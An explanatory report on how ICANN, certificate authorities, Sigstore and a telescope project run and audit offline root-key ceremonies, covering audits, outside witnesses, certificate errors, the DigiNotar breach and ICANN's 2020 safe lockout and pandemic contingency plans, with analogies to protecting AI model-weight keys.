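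ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023 describes an audit of the organization's controls. ICANN's managers asserted in writing that the controls had been effective all year. The auditor, which IANA (2024) names as RSM US LLP, then tested that assertion. It studied the system, assessed the risk that controls had failed, and gathered evidence on whether they had worked. In July 2024 the firm concluded that the managers' assertion was "fairly stated, in all material respects". The published report doesn't list the tests or their results. The firm also sends someone to watch ceremonies and attest that participants followed the script.

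According to IANA (2026), the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described. For example, it would be an exception if an auditor asked for the four signed log reviews from one year and staff could produce only three.

An exception to the script is different from an audit exception, and a year can have several of the former and still pass its audit. Olaf Kolkman, then at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, took part in the 23rd ceremony in November 2015. His account, *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* (Kolkman, 2015), mentions two exceptions to the script, neither of which worried him. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a session for days. IANA counts both years as exception-free. This is reasonable, because a witness who notices a departure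 from the script and writes it down is doing what the controls require, but "exception-free" does not mean that nothing went wrong.

The audit also has gaps. The 2023 report excludes Equinix, which runs the data centres housing both facilities and controls their outer two tiers. More importantly, ICANN's description of the audited system covers only the time from a ceremony's start to its close and leaves out the access control systems, though the same document describes the locked tiers and lists restricted access among ICANN's commitments. It is therefore unclear how closely the auditor looked at the months between ceremonies, when a break-in would be most likely.

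The description also puts the officers' smartcards in the equipment safes, although ICANN's procedures keep them in a different safe from the HSMs. This is probably loose wording, but the public report has too little detail for readers to be sure.

The audit is also a poor way to discover a theft quickly, because the auditor signed its opinion more than 19 months after the start of the period it covered. PTI both runs the ceremonies and is responsible for having them audited, though ICANN has at least changed audit firms since PricewaterhouseCoopers reported on the year to November 2015. Verisign's handling of the ZSK, the other half of the root's signing system, has its own audit, which Grant Thornton carried out for 2025.

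### What an outsider can check alone

The best evidence about the root key is in the root zone, which anyone can query. In the last quarter of 2026, an engineer could check ICANN's work as follows.

1. She obtains the root's trust anchors. IANA offers a tool that downloads and verifies them, and she can compare the result with the copy that came with her resolver software.
2. She asks a root server for the root's set of keys and the signature over it.
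3. She checks the signature with the public half of KSK-2024.
4. She compares the signature with the schedule for Ceremony 62.

If KSK-2024 made the signature, she knows that Verisign published the response for a successful switch, because the three spare responses all relied on KSK-2017. She doesn't need to trust a camera, a witness or an accountant to know this.

She can also repeat the group's hash check on her own copy of the operating system image.

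Neither check would reveal a stolen key. A thief would send forged answers to a chosen victim and leave the real root zone alone, so the engineer would see the same valid signatures. She can still confirm that ICANN and Verisign are publishing what the ceremony was meant to produce. A decryption key has no public output to check, so outsiders watching an AI developer's ceremony would have only the weaker kinds of evidence.

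### What rests on the witnesses

| Claim | Evidence open to anyone | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The root KSK signed the keys now in the root zone | The signature | The trust anchor |
| The laptop ran the published software | Image, hash and video | The video and the laptop's firmware |
| The group followed the script | Both scripts and three recordings | That nothing important happened out of shot |
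| The HSM made only the signatures in the logs | Logs | The HSM's own software |
| Nobody has used the officers' cards since the last session | Video of bags and their numbers | The officers' inspection and the unpublished door logs |
| No other copy of the key exists | Records of each known copy | Everyone who has handled a copy since ICANN generated the key |

The last claim, that no copy exists, is the hardest to support because filming can't show this. Witnesses can only check what a courier did in a hotel room by inspecting the bag afterwards.

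The HSM's log consists of messages that the HSM itself produced, so a device with a hidden flaw could leak the key while its log and the footage from all three cameras looked normal. Outsiders can rebuild the laptop's software from source code, but for the HSM they have to rely on its maker and the laboratory that tested the design.

The officers contribute to the evidence mainly by inspecting the bags, but their inspection covers only some of the boxes. If four of a site's seven officers attend, three boxes may stay shut, and three cards are enough to activate an HSM. Anyone in the safe room would still be able to see drilled locks. But someone who had secretly copied the keys to those three boxes could use the cards and reseal them in new bags, and nobody would find the wrong bag numbers until the absent officers next came or staff checked the remaining boxes. ICANN could close this gap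 by having the group inspect all seven bags at every session and open the absent officers' boxes under a rule agreed beforehand, but this would give someone else a way into those boxes.

A recording also can't show whether somebody has threatened the people in it.

### The charge of theatre

In July 2010, days after the signed root went live, Paul Hoffman, the director of the VPN Consortium, wrote on a cryptography mailing list that the key signing ceremonies were "just as much security theater" as other practices the list's members liked to mock (Hoffman, 2010). The term means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He also found the attention from the trade press disturbing. He didn't say in the message which steps he thought were useless.

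Hoffman was replying to a more specific complaint from Thierry Moreau. Moreau was willing to trust the root's signatures, but he objected that only tamper-evident packaging had protected the key material on its way from Culpeper to El Segundo. He wanted a group of courier officers, at least three of whom would have to act together. Hoffman compared this to criticising the colour of the theatre's curtains. Moreau's point has held up better than Hoffman's dismissal, since IANA's current courier rules address the same risk, though all the couriers are still staff.

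Hoffman later joined ICANN. He and three others wrote *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone* (Abley, Schlyter and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard on how IANA distributes the root's public key. The draft doesn't show whether he changed his mind about the ceremonies.

Kolkman's account of the 2015 session contains the best answer to Hoffman, though it was not written as a reply to him. Kolkman would expect ICANN to say so if its staff had drilled open the boxes in an emergency, but he wants someone to verify that they haven't. That is why the officers check the boxes and bags for damage, and why he published a signed-off account of what he saw. He made two more attestations in a post for the Internet Society after the 25th ceremony.

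This is a good defence of the inspection, but not of everything else in the room. A fair test of each step is which attack it would stop or expose. Reading out the hash of Verisign's request exposes a substituted file, and comparing bag numbers exposes a swapped bag. The live broadcast doesn't stop any attack in the room, and an officer standing beside the laptop sees far more than a viewer at home. Some participants don't mind the comparison with the stage. LACNIC, the Latin American address registry, titled its blog account of one ceremony *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key*.

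### What publication adds, and what it costs

Publishing the draft script and the software lets people outside ICANN find mistakes before they affect the key. The staff who assemble the audit bundle are among the people being audited, but once the finished record is published and outsiders have downloaded the video and annotated script, nobody at ICANN can secretly change them. The risk of being noticed years later may also deter insiders from departing from the script, but that depends on whether people actually study the recordings, and few probably do.

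The SOC 3 report and the destruction certificate mainly give outsiders confidence. Outsiders can't use either to detect an attack, although the audit behind the report may well lead staff to keep better records. That confidence matters because ICANN can't order resolver operators to install the root key.

The direct costs are modest and consist mostly of staff time and the auditor's fee, since storing 12 gigabytes per session is cheap. Publishing the video also lets criminals study the room, the equipment and the routine, and see the faces of the people whose keys they would need. ICANN can accept this because its locks, quorums and safes are meant to work against people who know all about them. The officers take on more of the risk, since anyone who wanted to threaten three of them would know whom to look for.

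## How certificate authorities run their offline root keys

Certificate authorities take many of the same precautions with their root keys, but mostly in private. ICANN publishes so much because it can't order anyone to install its key. A certificate authority only has to persuade the few companies that make the main browsers and operating systems to trust its root, so its ceremonies have to satisfy those companies and an auditor.

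### The rules for making and using a root key

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in a body called the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* apply to every authority in a chain of trust for websites, from the root down. An authority that generates a root key has three duties.

1. It must write a script and follow it.
2. It must have a qualified auditor watch the whole process, or film all of it.
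3. It must obtain a report in which a qualified auditor gives an opinion on whether it followed the script and protected the key.

A certificate authority has the same duties when it generates a key for an intermediate that another organisation will run. For its own intermediates, the script and the auditor or video recording are only recommended. In every case, staff in trusted roles must generate the key inside an HSM in a physically secured place. No one person may be able to generate the key alone or know all the secrets involved.

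Filming the session lets the auditor judge it from her office, which is cheaper than sending her, but she can't ask anyone to turn a bag over or reread a serial number.

The rules are looser once the key exists. At least two people in trusted roles must act together to store the key, back it up or recover it. For the root to sign anything, an authorised person must deliberately issue a direct command, so an authority can't connect its root to a system that signs requests automatically. This rule ensures that a person decided to sign, though they may still have signed the wrong thing.

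When a certificate authority needs a new intermediate, two employees can take the HSM out of its safe, sign the intermediate's certificate and lock the HSM away again without any outsider present. An auditor may look at the records months later. The same kind of session at ICANN requires at least seven people, three of them outside volunteers.

Separate rules cover the computers around the key. Version 1.4 of the CA/Browser Forum's network security requirements, since replaced, required authorities to keep root systems in a highly secure area and either offline or air-gapped. "Offline" is ambiguous, because a computer that is switched off but still cabled to the office network might count. The CA/Browser Forum (2024) defines "air-gapped" more strictly, as physically and logically separated, disconnected and isolated from all other systems.

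Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025), a certificate authority is also responsible for everything its contractors do and must tell its auditors which tasks it has contracted out. But ICANN's audit excludes the company that runs its buildings.

Governments have applied these rules to other keys. A US federal regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires states that run their own certificate systems to follow both sets of rules and an international standard for mobile driving licences. An AI developer could likewise adopt the parts about scripts, trusted roles and key storage instead of inventing its own rules.

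### Auditors and browser makers

Most authorities choose between two families of audit. In a WebTrust audit, accountants test a written assertion by the authority's managers, much as ICANN's auditor does, using criteria that the Canadian accountants' body publishes. In an ETSI audit, accredited assessors check the authority against requirements published by ETSI, a European standards body. Under either system, successive annual audits must cover the authority's work without a gap.

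Preparing for an audit can uncover faults. According to Mozilla's public bug tracker (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025), the certificate authority Let's Encrypt was gathering evidence for its WebTrust audit when it found, and then reported, that it had not properly dealt with some vulnerabilities detected by its weekly scans.

Audits matter more because browser makers act on the results through root programmes, which decide whose roots their software trusts. An authority applies to have its root included, and the Chrome Root Program expects the root to be useful to people browsing the web. The programmes share a record of authorities and their audits, the Common CA Database (CCADB). In Mozilla Bugzilla's *TWCA*, an authority treats a missing audit report for its email certificates as an incident that it must explain in public.

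CCADB's *Incidents* calls for a report from an authority that has broken a rule, giving the underlying cause and how the authority will prevent a repeat. Anyone can read the report and question the authority about it, and other authorities can learn from it. Certificate authorities are more open than ICANN in this respect, since ICANN's audits report only whether a control failed.

The strongest penalty is removal, which Chrome can apply gradually. In one case on Mozilla Bugzilla (2026), an authority with seven faulty intermediate certificates accepted a phase-out with a cut-off at the end of 30 September 2026. Public logs timestamp website certificates, and under such a phase-out Chrome continues to accept the root's certificates that were logged before the cut-off and rejects newer ones. Customers' websites keep working until their existing certificates expire.

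### Let's Encrypt's ceremony in Utah

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, had two roots, X1 and X2, that were ten and five years old by 2025, and it planned a ceremony to create their successors. On 18 July, nearly seven weeks before the ceremony, Gable (2025) published the plan, *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*, on a Mozilla mailing list with sample versions of every certificate, and asked readers to look for mistakes that Let's Encrypt's own designs and checking software had missed.

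The plan was for two new roots, YR and YE, which use different signature algorithms. Each would sign certificates for three intermediates. The old roots would also sign certificates for the new ones, which is known as cross-signing. Suppose an old phone trusts X1 but has never received YR. A website can send its own certificate, the intermediate's certificate and X1's certificate for YR, and the phone can follow the signatures up to X1. A newer browser that has dropped X1 can stop at YR.

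Let's Encrypt made the cross-signed certificates valid for seven years instead of five so they would not be about to expire at its next root ceremony, which it expects in 2030.

According to *ceremony*, the documentation for Let's Encrypt's open-source ceremony tool, a single configuration file controls each operation, so that people can check one file instead of a long series of typed commands. Creating a root such as YE goes roughly as follows.

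1. Staff write a configuration file that gives the type of key, the contents of the certificate and the place in the HSM where the key should go.
2. They rehearse with a software imitation of an HSM and publish the sample certificates.
3. At the ceremony, the tool reads the file and has the real HSM generate the key.
4. The tool generates a second, disposable key of the same type and uses it to sign a fake certificate with the planned contents.
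5. The tool runs the fake certificate through zlint, a program that checks certificates against published rules. If zlint finds a fault, staff can stop before the real key has signed anything.
6. The HSM signs the real certificate, and the tool saves it.

The developers added steps 4 and 5 to take every possible precaution before issuing a new root or intermediate certificate, according to their note reproduced on Coveralls, a service that tracks software tests. The disposable key matters because nobody can withdraw a signature. If staff sign a faulty certificate with the real key, they have to report it even if they delete the file, and someone may have kept a copy.

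The same tool can also generate an intermediate's key, sign its certificate, cross-sign certificates and produce revocation lists, which name certificates that browsers should no longer trust. The documentation's example list is valid for a year, so a root key on that schedule would have to come out of storage at least annually, even if there were no new certificates to sign.

The ceremony took place in Utah on 3 September 2025. In its *Report of the Independent Accountant*, the accounting firm BDO says it read the script beforehand, watched every step and tested the controls over the private keys, their backups, and the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them. On 30 September it gave its opinion that the managers' account of the ceremony was fairly stated. The report lists the new roots' fingerprints, so readers can match them to the certificates that Let's Encrypt publishes.

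Outsiders can study much of the software, but they can't reproduce the session exactly. The Let's Encrypt repository contains configuration files "nearly identical" to the ones staff used, and the organisation explained in a forum discussion, *Preview of our upcoming Root Ceremony*, that the published run script is only a demonstration. Let's Encrypt's users have to rely on BDO to confirm what ran in the room, whereas ICANN's viewers can check the hash of the exact software image.

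### A mistake that every check missed

The ceremony seems to have gone as planned, but three of the certificates it produced broke a rule.

A certificate can include an extended key usage field, which lists the purposes the certificate may serve. CCADB policy requires every cross-signed intermediate certificate issued since 15 June 2025 to list website authentication in that field. Let's Encrypt's new cross-signed certificates did not list it.

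| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2025 | The rule takes effect |
| 18 July 2025 | Let's Encrypt publishes sample certificates for review |
| 3 September 2025 | It generates the new keys and signs the certificates |
| 30 September 2025 | BDO issues its opinion |
| 24 November 2025 | Let's Encrypt starts using the new hierarchy in its test system |
| 8 May 2026 | It learns of the mistake and stops issuing certificates |

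On that day in May, Let's Encrypt stopped all certificate issuance at 18:37 UTC and resumed at 21:03 using its older roots, according to Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026), which copied the authority's status updates. The first update begins "We have been made aware", which suggests that somebody outside the team noticed the fault.

In Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), staff announced that they would revoke and replace the three certificates: X1's certificates for X2 and YR, and X2's certificate for YE. Websites' own certificates still met the rules, so staff left those alone, but they recommended that some customers renew because their sites might otherwise not connect to the old roots. The thread *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13, 20th, and 27th* (2026) adds that Let's Encrypt postponed a wider move to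 the new intermediates while it studied the effects.

The explanation is probably that the tool was built to treat cross-signed certificates and intermediates differently, while CCADB's rule counts a cross-signed root as an intermediate. The tool always adds the website entry to intermediates, but its documentation describes a cross-signed certificate as different from an intermediate, partly because it has no extended key usages. That wording was still there in December 2025, three months after the ceremony.

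If so, everyone followed the script and the software's instructions. BDO could have watched more closely and still missed the fault, because its job was to compare the session with the script, and its opinion covered only the two root keys. Zlint applies only the rules programmed into it, and evidently none of them caught this fault. Readers of the mailing list missed it too. Sándor Szőke of Microsec, a Hungarian certificate authority, reviewed the plan and asked one question, about a different field.

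Let's Encrypt has since missed a compliance deadline. According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *Let's Encrypt* (2026), its published policy lacked a statement that Chrome had required from 15 June 2026. Staff had been tracking the requirement but did not make the change in time. In September 2026 Let's Encrypt also listed an incident in which revocation lists from its roots lacked a reason code. A root key signs those lists, so correcting them probably meant using the key again.

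A script for an AI developer's key could contain the same sort of mistake. If it set up a wrapping key that released data keys to the wrong group of servers, honest staff and careful witnesses would follow the script and install the fault. To catch this, someone who didn't write the script could check each setting against the current requirements shortly before the session. Let's Encrypt could replace its certificates after eight months with little harm done, but by then a developer might have given its weights to machines that should never have had them.

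### Errors at other authorities

IdenTrust, an American authority, had made a similar omission years earlier. In October 2020, its staff found that two intermediate certificates lacked the extended key usage field (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2020). They caught the error in a final review before putting the certificates into service, which limited the damage, but IdenTrust's root had already signed both.

IdenTrust's 2024 incident is more worrying because staff tried to recover so quickly. According to the company's timeline on Mozilla Bugzilla, operators began a ceremony at 13:45 to create an intermediate certificate, but at 15:00 they created a malformed root certificate instead. Five minutes later, an operator started a second ceremony and produced the expected intermediate. That certificate was also faulty, and the checking program did not detect the fault. IdenTrust learned of it from a comment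 on its public report about the first error.

Five minutes is hardly enough time to find out why a ceremony produced the wrong output, let alone to revise and test the script. ICANN's rules require a session to end when certain checks fail, which helps because an operator who has just made an embarrassing mistake is badly placed to decide whether to continue. A certificate authority could go further and require a new script and a fresh rehearsal after any unexpected signature.

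On 21 August 2026, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2026), Chrome's root programme told SECOM, a Japanese certificate authority, that cross-signing one of its newer roots had brought intermediates run by JPRS, Japan's domain registry, into Chrome's trust without permission. SECOM had not worked out that everything under the newer root, including the existing JPRS intermediates, would become trusted once a root that Chrome trusted had signed it.

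A program that checks one certificate at a time can't detect what else would become trusted if the certificate were signed, because the certificate itself may be well formed. Somebody has to list those additions. An AI developer faces the same problem when it approves a computing cluster to receive a key, since the approval may also admit every program and administrator that the cluster already accepts.

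### DigiNotar

These authorities all made their own mistakes. At DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, an attacker was able to use the signing systems for himself.

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached its secure network on 1 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. SecurityWeek reported that he went on to control all eight of its certificate servers. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) investigated the breach for the Dutch interior ministry. They identified 531 false certificates covering 53 names, and the list was not exhaustive, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*.

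*Operation Black Tulip*, an account by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists Google and Skype among the names on the false certificates. For almost two months, somebody used these certificates to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran. The certificate authority, DigiNotar, did not report the attack promptly and went bankrupt after it became public. SecurityWeek reports investigators' earlier estimate that the incident exposed about 300,000 Iranians.

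DigiNotar kept its private keys in HSMs that staff activated with smartcards. This may well have stopped the intruder from copying the keys, but he still obtained false certificates signed with them. An HSM signs only while its key is active, so the keys must have been active when he requested the certificates. Threatpost reports that DigiNotar had no records showing whether anyone had used a smartcard to activate the keys. Staff may have left them active for routine work, but the missing records make this hard to establish.

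DigiNotar also stored its logs on the certificate servers, and SecurityWeek reports that the intruder altered them. He could not have altered a paper log kept beside the HSM and initialed by two people at each activation. Such a log would have shown investigators when the keys were available, though it wouldn't have stopped him from using them during those hours.

The rule about deliberate commands protects a root from this kind of attack because a person must be present when it signs. The rule can't apply to intermediates, which have to sign customer certificates around the clock. An AI developer's wrapping key is more like an intermediate than a root. If an intruder controls a server that is allowed to request decrypted keys, the HSM will return them to the intruder, however carefully staff generated the wrapping key inside it.

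### Ceremonies for two people, or for none in the same room

Smaller organisations have found simpler ways to keep some of the protection. CCAT, a telescope project with a data centre at the University of Cologne, set up its own internal certificate authority on 29 April 2026. CCAT's *Offline Root Ceremony Playbook* requires only two people, an operator and a witness. The witness reads each command aloud before the operator runs it, and the operator confirms the output line by line. If any of the opening checks fails, they must stop and plan again.

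Two people who know each other well can easily collude, so this arrangement mainly catches mistakes. The project published its script and an account of what went wrong. According to CCAT's *Lessons learned* (2026), one program on the USB stick was too old to have an option the script relied on. The plan also left two HSMs plugged in at once and relied on their labels to distinguish them. New devices have no labels, and the software would pick whichever it found first, so the operator could have initialised the wrong one. A full rehearsal with the same USB stick and two blank HSMs might have exposed both problems.

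CCAT's *Certificate authority ceremonies* calls for repeating the process about every ten years, or sooner if the threat changes. If the root's HSM leaves the safe in uncontrolled conditions, staff must treat the key as compromised. IANA applies the same standard when a courier's chain of custody is broken. A small project can adopt this rule at no cost until it has to act on it.

Sigstore, an open-source service for signing software, does not need its key holders to meet. Its instructions describe a ceremony that takes place largely in a code repository. When Sigstore started in 2021, it had five key holders from different organisations. Each had a hardware token holding a separate private key, and any three could approve a new root file, which lists the keys that users' software should trust.

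1. An organiser prepares the new root file with empty places for signatures.
2. Each holder downloads the file, checks it, signs it with her token and submits the signature as a proposed change.
3. Reviewers check that the file lists the expected holders, and that it requires the expected number of signatures.
4. Once enough holders have signed, the organisers publish the file, and users' software checks the signatures itself.

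ICANN has one private key, and activating the devices that hold it requires a quorum. Sigstore has no single root key to steal, because users' software counts signatures from separate keys. Someone who steals one token still needs two more holders to sign, and the other holders can replace the stolen key by signing a new root file.

The weak point in Sigstore's process is each holder's own computer, where malware could display the correct file while sending a different one to the token. At an ICANN session, everyone sees the same screen and hears the same words, and the computer starts from software with a published hash. Sigstore's holders work alone, on machines that nobody else has inspected. Using different machines helps only if they don't share a fault, and a malicious update to the signing program could compromise all of them at once.

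Separate signatures can't decrypt a file, but an AI developer could use tokens this way to control the HSM's settings. For example, the HSM could require three signed approvals before it releases data keys to a new group of servers. Token holders in different cities could approve a request within an hour, and the signed requests would remain as a record.

Outsiders have different roles in these arrangements. At ICANN, absent volunteers can prevent an ordinary session from going ahead, and Sigstore's key holders can block a new root file if enough of them refuse to approve it. BDO's accountants could have refused to give Let's Encrypt a clean opinion, but they held no card needed to operate the HSM.

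| | ICANN | Let's Encrypt | Sigstore | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | 7 to open every lock, usually 13 or more present | At least 2 under the Baseline Requirements | 3 of 5 key holders at the start, each working alone | 2 |
| Frequency | Usually four times a year | New roots about every five years, with other uses of the root key in between | When the root file changes or nears its expiry date | About every ten years |
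| Outsiders | Volunteers hold credentials, and an auditor attends | An auditor watches root key generation | Key holders come from several organisations | None required |
| Publication | Exact scripts, video, logs and software | Sample certificates, the tool, near-identical configuration files and the auditor's report | Instructions, proposed changes and the signed root file | The script and an account of what went wrong |

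## Lockouts, absent key holders and emergency recovery

ICANN needs more people and more working locks to use its key than a certificate authority does, so more things can stop a session, though nothing did for almost ten years. Kim Davies (2020), who heads the IANA functions at ICANN, reports in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that staff had solved every problem on the day and had never needed the reserve day that follows each ceremony. In February 2020 a safe lock failed, and by April the crypto officers could not travel.

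### The safe that would not open

Ceremony 40 was due to start in El Segundo at 1 p.m. on 12 February 2020, to sign Verisign's keys for April to June and retire an old HSM. The manufacturer was discontinuing the locks on both safes, so staff planned to replace them beforehand. A crypto officer who was there writes in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that staff had no trouble with the first safe. On 11 February the lock on the second safe, which held at least one of the HSMs, accepted its combination, but the bolt did not move.

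Some outsiders suspected neglect, including a reader who commented on Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) and pointed to November 2019 footage of staff struggling to open a safe. Davies replied that the footage showed a different lock. He said that ICANN had already flagged the lock that failed, that staff were opening the safe to replace it, and that crypto officers were present for the work.

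Staff first had to work out what was wrong. The safe controller might have misdialled the combination, which is easy to do on these locks, and repeated failures lengthen the wait before the next attempt. Nobody could see inside the door, and a clumsy repair could trigger the safe's defences.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The lock fails, and Davies announces that evening that ICANN is postponing the ceremony |
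| 12 February | Staff brief the officers and plan to drill on the 14th and hold the ceremony at 10 a.m. on the 15th |
| 14 February, morning | A locksmith begins work |
| 15 February, about 2 p.m. | Davies reports that the safe is open and that workers are fitting a new lock |
| 15 February, 5 p.m. | The ceremony begins |

ICANN had expected the drilling, which the lock's manufacturer recommended, to take a few hours. It took about 20 hours over two days because unusual materials in the safe triggered the lock's anti-break-in mechanisms. The ceremony started three days and four hours late, although Davies counts four days, probably because it was already 16 February in UTC by then.

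ICANN also had a replica facility in Culpeper, and IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) mentions that the ceremony could move there. But the officers who had flown to California held keys to boxes in El Segundo, so a session in Culpeper would have needed at least three of that site's own officers at a few days' notice. ICANN was lucky that three of the officers already in El Segundo could stay on, one of whom finished just in time to catch a postponed flight to Melbourne.

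Drilling the safe weakened security fairly little. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, IANA staff took turns keeping the facility secure while the locksmith worked. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) lists 15 video files of the drilling, from three cameras, totalling about 23 gigabytes. Anyone who had reached into the safe would still have had to open sealed bags, which the group could check before using their contents. The main drawback was that an outsider with power tools spent two days beside the safes. The group also skipped some optional tasks at the ceremony to save time.

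The repair also gave a rough measure of the safe's strength. A certified locksmith with the manufacturer's instructions and no interference needed 20 hours to open it. He was trying not to damage the contents, so a thief might be quicker, but a thief would probably still need far longer than a guard takes to answer an alarm.

### A session without the crypto officers

Ceremony 41 was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020. ICANN planned to sign keys for July to September, introduce an HSM and replace two crypto officers. It had designed its facilities so that staff could run a ceremony alone in a disaster. But in *Root KSK Updates*, a set of slides from that March, Davies acknowledged that nobody had properly defined when they were allowed to do so.

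ICANN wrote the missing conditions in a few weeks. The policy authority changed the rules on 6 April, and the board approved a plan ten days later. ICANN's board minutes (2020) list four options, from most to least desirable.

| Option | Plan | When ICANN would move to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hold the ceremony in Culpeper as scheduled | The head of the IANA functions was not confident that it could go ahead |
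| B | Hold it with people already in the United States | ICANN's president was not confident in it, or it could not happen by 8 May |
| C | Hold it in El Segundo with staff from the Los Angeles area | It could not happen by 19 June, and the board agreed |
| D | Stop signing the root zone | None |

Option B depended on all three of the Culpeper officers who lived in the United States, out of seven in total. One of them could not come on 23 April, so the session would have needed a new date, and all three would have had to be in good health.

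ICANN chose option C. In a March message that Myasoedov (2020) quotes, Davies said the officers' credentials could be reached by drilling their deposit boxes or by having the officers send in their keys. ICANN chose the second, and four of El Segundo's seven officers agreed to send theirs. The Register describes the arrangements.

1. Each officer wrapped the box key in opaque material, sealed it in a tamper-evident bag and sent it to Los Angeles. A different member of staff received each one.
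2. The bags stayed shut until the session, where each officer could see on video whether the key had arrived in the condition in which it had left.
3. Staff used the keys to open the boxes and the officers' cards to activate the HSM.
4. Afterwards the staff wrapped the keys again, and four employees separately arranged for couriers to return them.

The opaque wrapping matters because a good photograph can be enough to copy a key.

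ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes a ceremony with seven people in the room, all of them ICANN or PTI staff. Everyone else, including the officers, took part remotely on a private video call in which they could interrupt, and the outside auditor watched from elsewhere. The company running the building could have closed it, so IANA also had to get a special waiver to enter.

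The session produced signatures for nine months instead of three. Log names in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) show that the signing program started once for each quarter, at 11:42, 11:50 and 11:54 a.m., so the two extra quarters took only a few minutes each. ICANN kept the extra signatures and released them one quarter at a time. Pavez (2020), who managed IANA's cryptographic keys, announced on 16 November that Verisign had received the last batch.

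The pandemic lasted longer than the plan covered, so ICANN's board passed a resolution in December 2020, *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies*. It allowed the same format for 2021, with the first session generating another nine months of signatures.

### What the officers' absence cost

Sergey Myasoedov warned on a mailing list for DNS operators that opening the credentials without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the model of outside representatives. Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that he hoped confidence did not rest on the officers alone, since ICANN also had an outside auditor and published its footage, software and logs.

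The sharper objection to the plan to drill the boxes concerned the weeks after the session. New locks would need new keys, and staff would hold all of them until the officers could collect theirs. Kisteleki (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, quotes Warren Kumari asking how ICANN could prove that nobody used the keys once the cameras were off. Kisteleki thought it could not, and that people would have to trust the staff.

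Kumari's question is a good argument for using couriers. An officer whose key is returned by post can keep using it in the old lock, so staff aren't left holding working keys. Someone could still have copied a key before returning it, so the main safeguard was the numbered bag inside the box.

Sending the keys by courier still left the officers unable to withhold their cards on 23 April, because employees held every card and key. An officer in another country could only object over video. The officers had made their decision earlier, when they agreed to send the keys, and even then their veto was limited because ICANN had told them that the alternative was drilling.

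ICANN later summarised the feedback as "universally positive". Davies had consulted the officers, auditors and suppliers before the session and described them as broadly supportive.

Signing nine months ahead also created a security risk. Verisign must have created its working keys for the first quarter of 2021 by April 2020, because the signing program checks for them. Those keys and ICANN's signatures over them therefore existed for most of a year before anyone needed them. A thief who stole both could have forged root records until April 2021. Because ICANN held back each quarter's signatures until that quarter approached, the thief would have had to steal from both organisations.

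ICANN also put off the new HSM and the replacement of the two officers, which was easy to accept.

### How long ICANN has after a missed session

A missed session causes no immediate failure, because the current quarter's signatures remain valid until about ten days into the next quarter. If the 2020 sessions followed the same schedule as recent ones, the deadlines were as follows.

| Session | Planned date | Last existing signature expired or expires | Time to recover |
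|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 February 2020 | 11 April 2020 | 59 days |
| 41 | 23 April 2020 | 11 July 2020 | 79 days |
| 61 | 30 April 2026 | 11 July 2026 | 72 days |
| 62 | 12 August 2026 | 10 October 2026 | 59 days |
| 63 | 12 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | 59 days |

The 2020 dates agree with the board's warning that validation would begin to fail in July if nobody held Ceremony 41. That session had more slack than usual because ICANN had scheduled it early in the quarter. February's four-day delay used up about a fifteenth of the time available.

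After the deadline, resolvers that check signatures would reject the root's key set. A resolver could keep using records for org that it had already checked, normally for up to a day, so failures would spread over some hours. Domains that never adopted DNSSEC would fail too, because a resolver needs valid signatures from the root to confirm that a domain below it is unsigned.

Under Option D, ICANN would have stopped signing the root, and any resolver with a stored trust anchor would have treated the unsigned zone as a forgery. Every operator of such a resolver would have had to switch off DNSSEC validation. ICANN expected a high risk of widespread outages because it could not reach them all. If it had waited until the 19 June cut-off, it would have had 22 days to try to contact them.

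When a failure happens matters as much as what fails. If ICANN had lost every copy of its key the day before Ceremony 62, it would have had 60 days of valid signatures left. A day after the ceremony, it would have had 150 days, provided the new signed response was safe. After the April 2020 ceremony, which produced nine months of signatures, it would have had almost a year.

Obser and Pels (2025) make the same point for other zones in *DNSSEC Key Restore*, a draft on recovering from lost DNSSEC keys. A zone that loses its private key keeps working until its signatures expire, so its operator has time to plan. A hasty repair can cause the outage the operator is trying to prevent.

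An AI developer that loses access to its decryption key has less time to restore it before service stops. If its HSMs fail, servers that have already loaded the weights can keep running, but the developer can't start new ones. A power cut at the data centre would then stop all the running servers at once, and the developer couldn't restart them until it recovered the key.

### Three disasters and three ways out

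The October 2025 version of IANA's disaster recovery procedure covers three failures: ICANN can't make signatures in time, a thief has the private key, or every HSM has failed. It applies only if ICANN can't fix the problem by rescheduling or repairing something before the signatures expire. The staff's response depends mainly on whether they can enter a facility and who can get there.

| Disaster | Circumstances | Who has to be there | What staff open, rebuild or make | Key that signs next |
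|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN can't sign | A site is open, but the officers can't come | Staff | They use keys sent by the officers, or drill the boxes | The existing root key |
| ICANN can't sign | Both sites are closed | Staff | They make a key in an HSM somewhere else | A temporary key |
| Someone has stolen the key | A site is open and the officers can come | Staff and officers | They destroy the old key if possible, make a new one and replace the affected hardware | A new root key |
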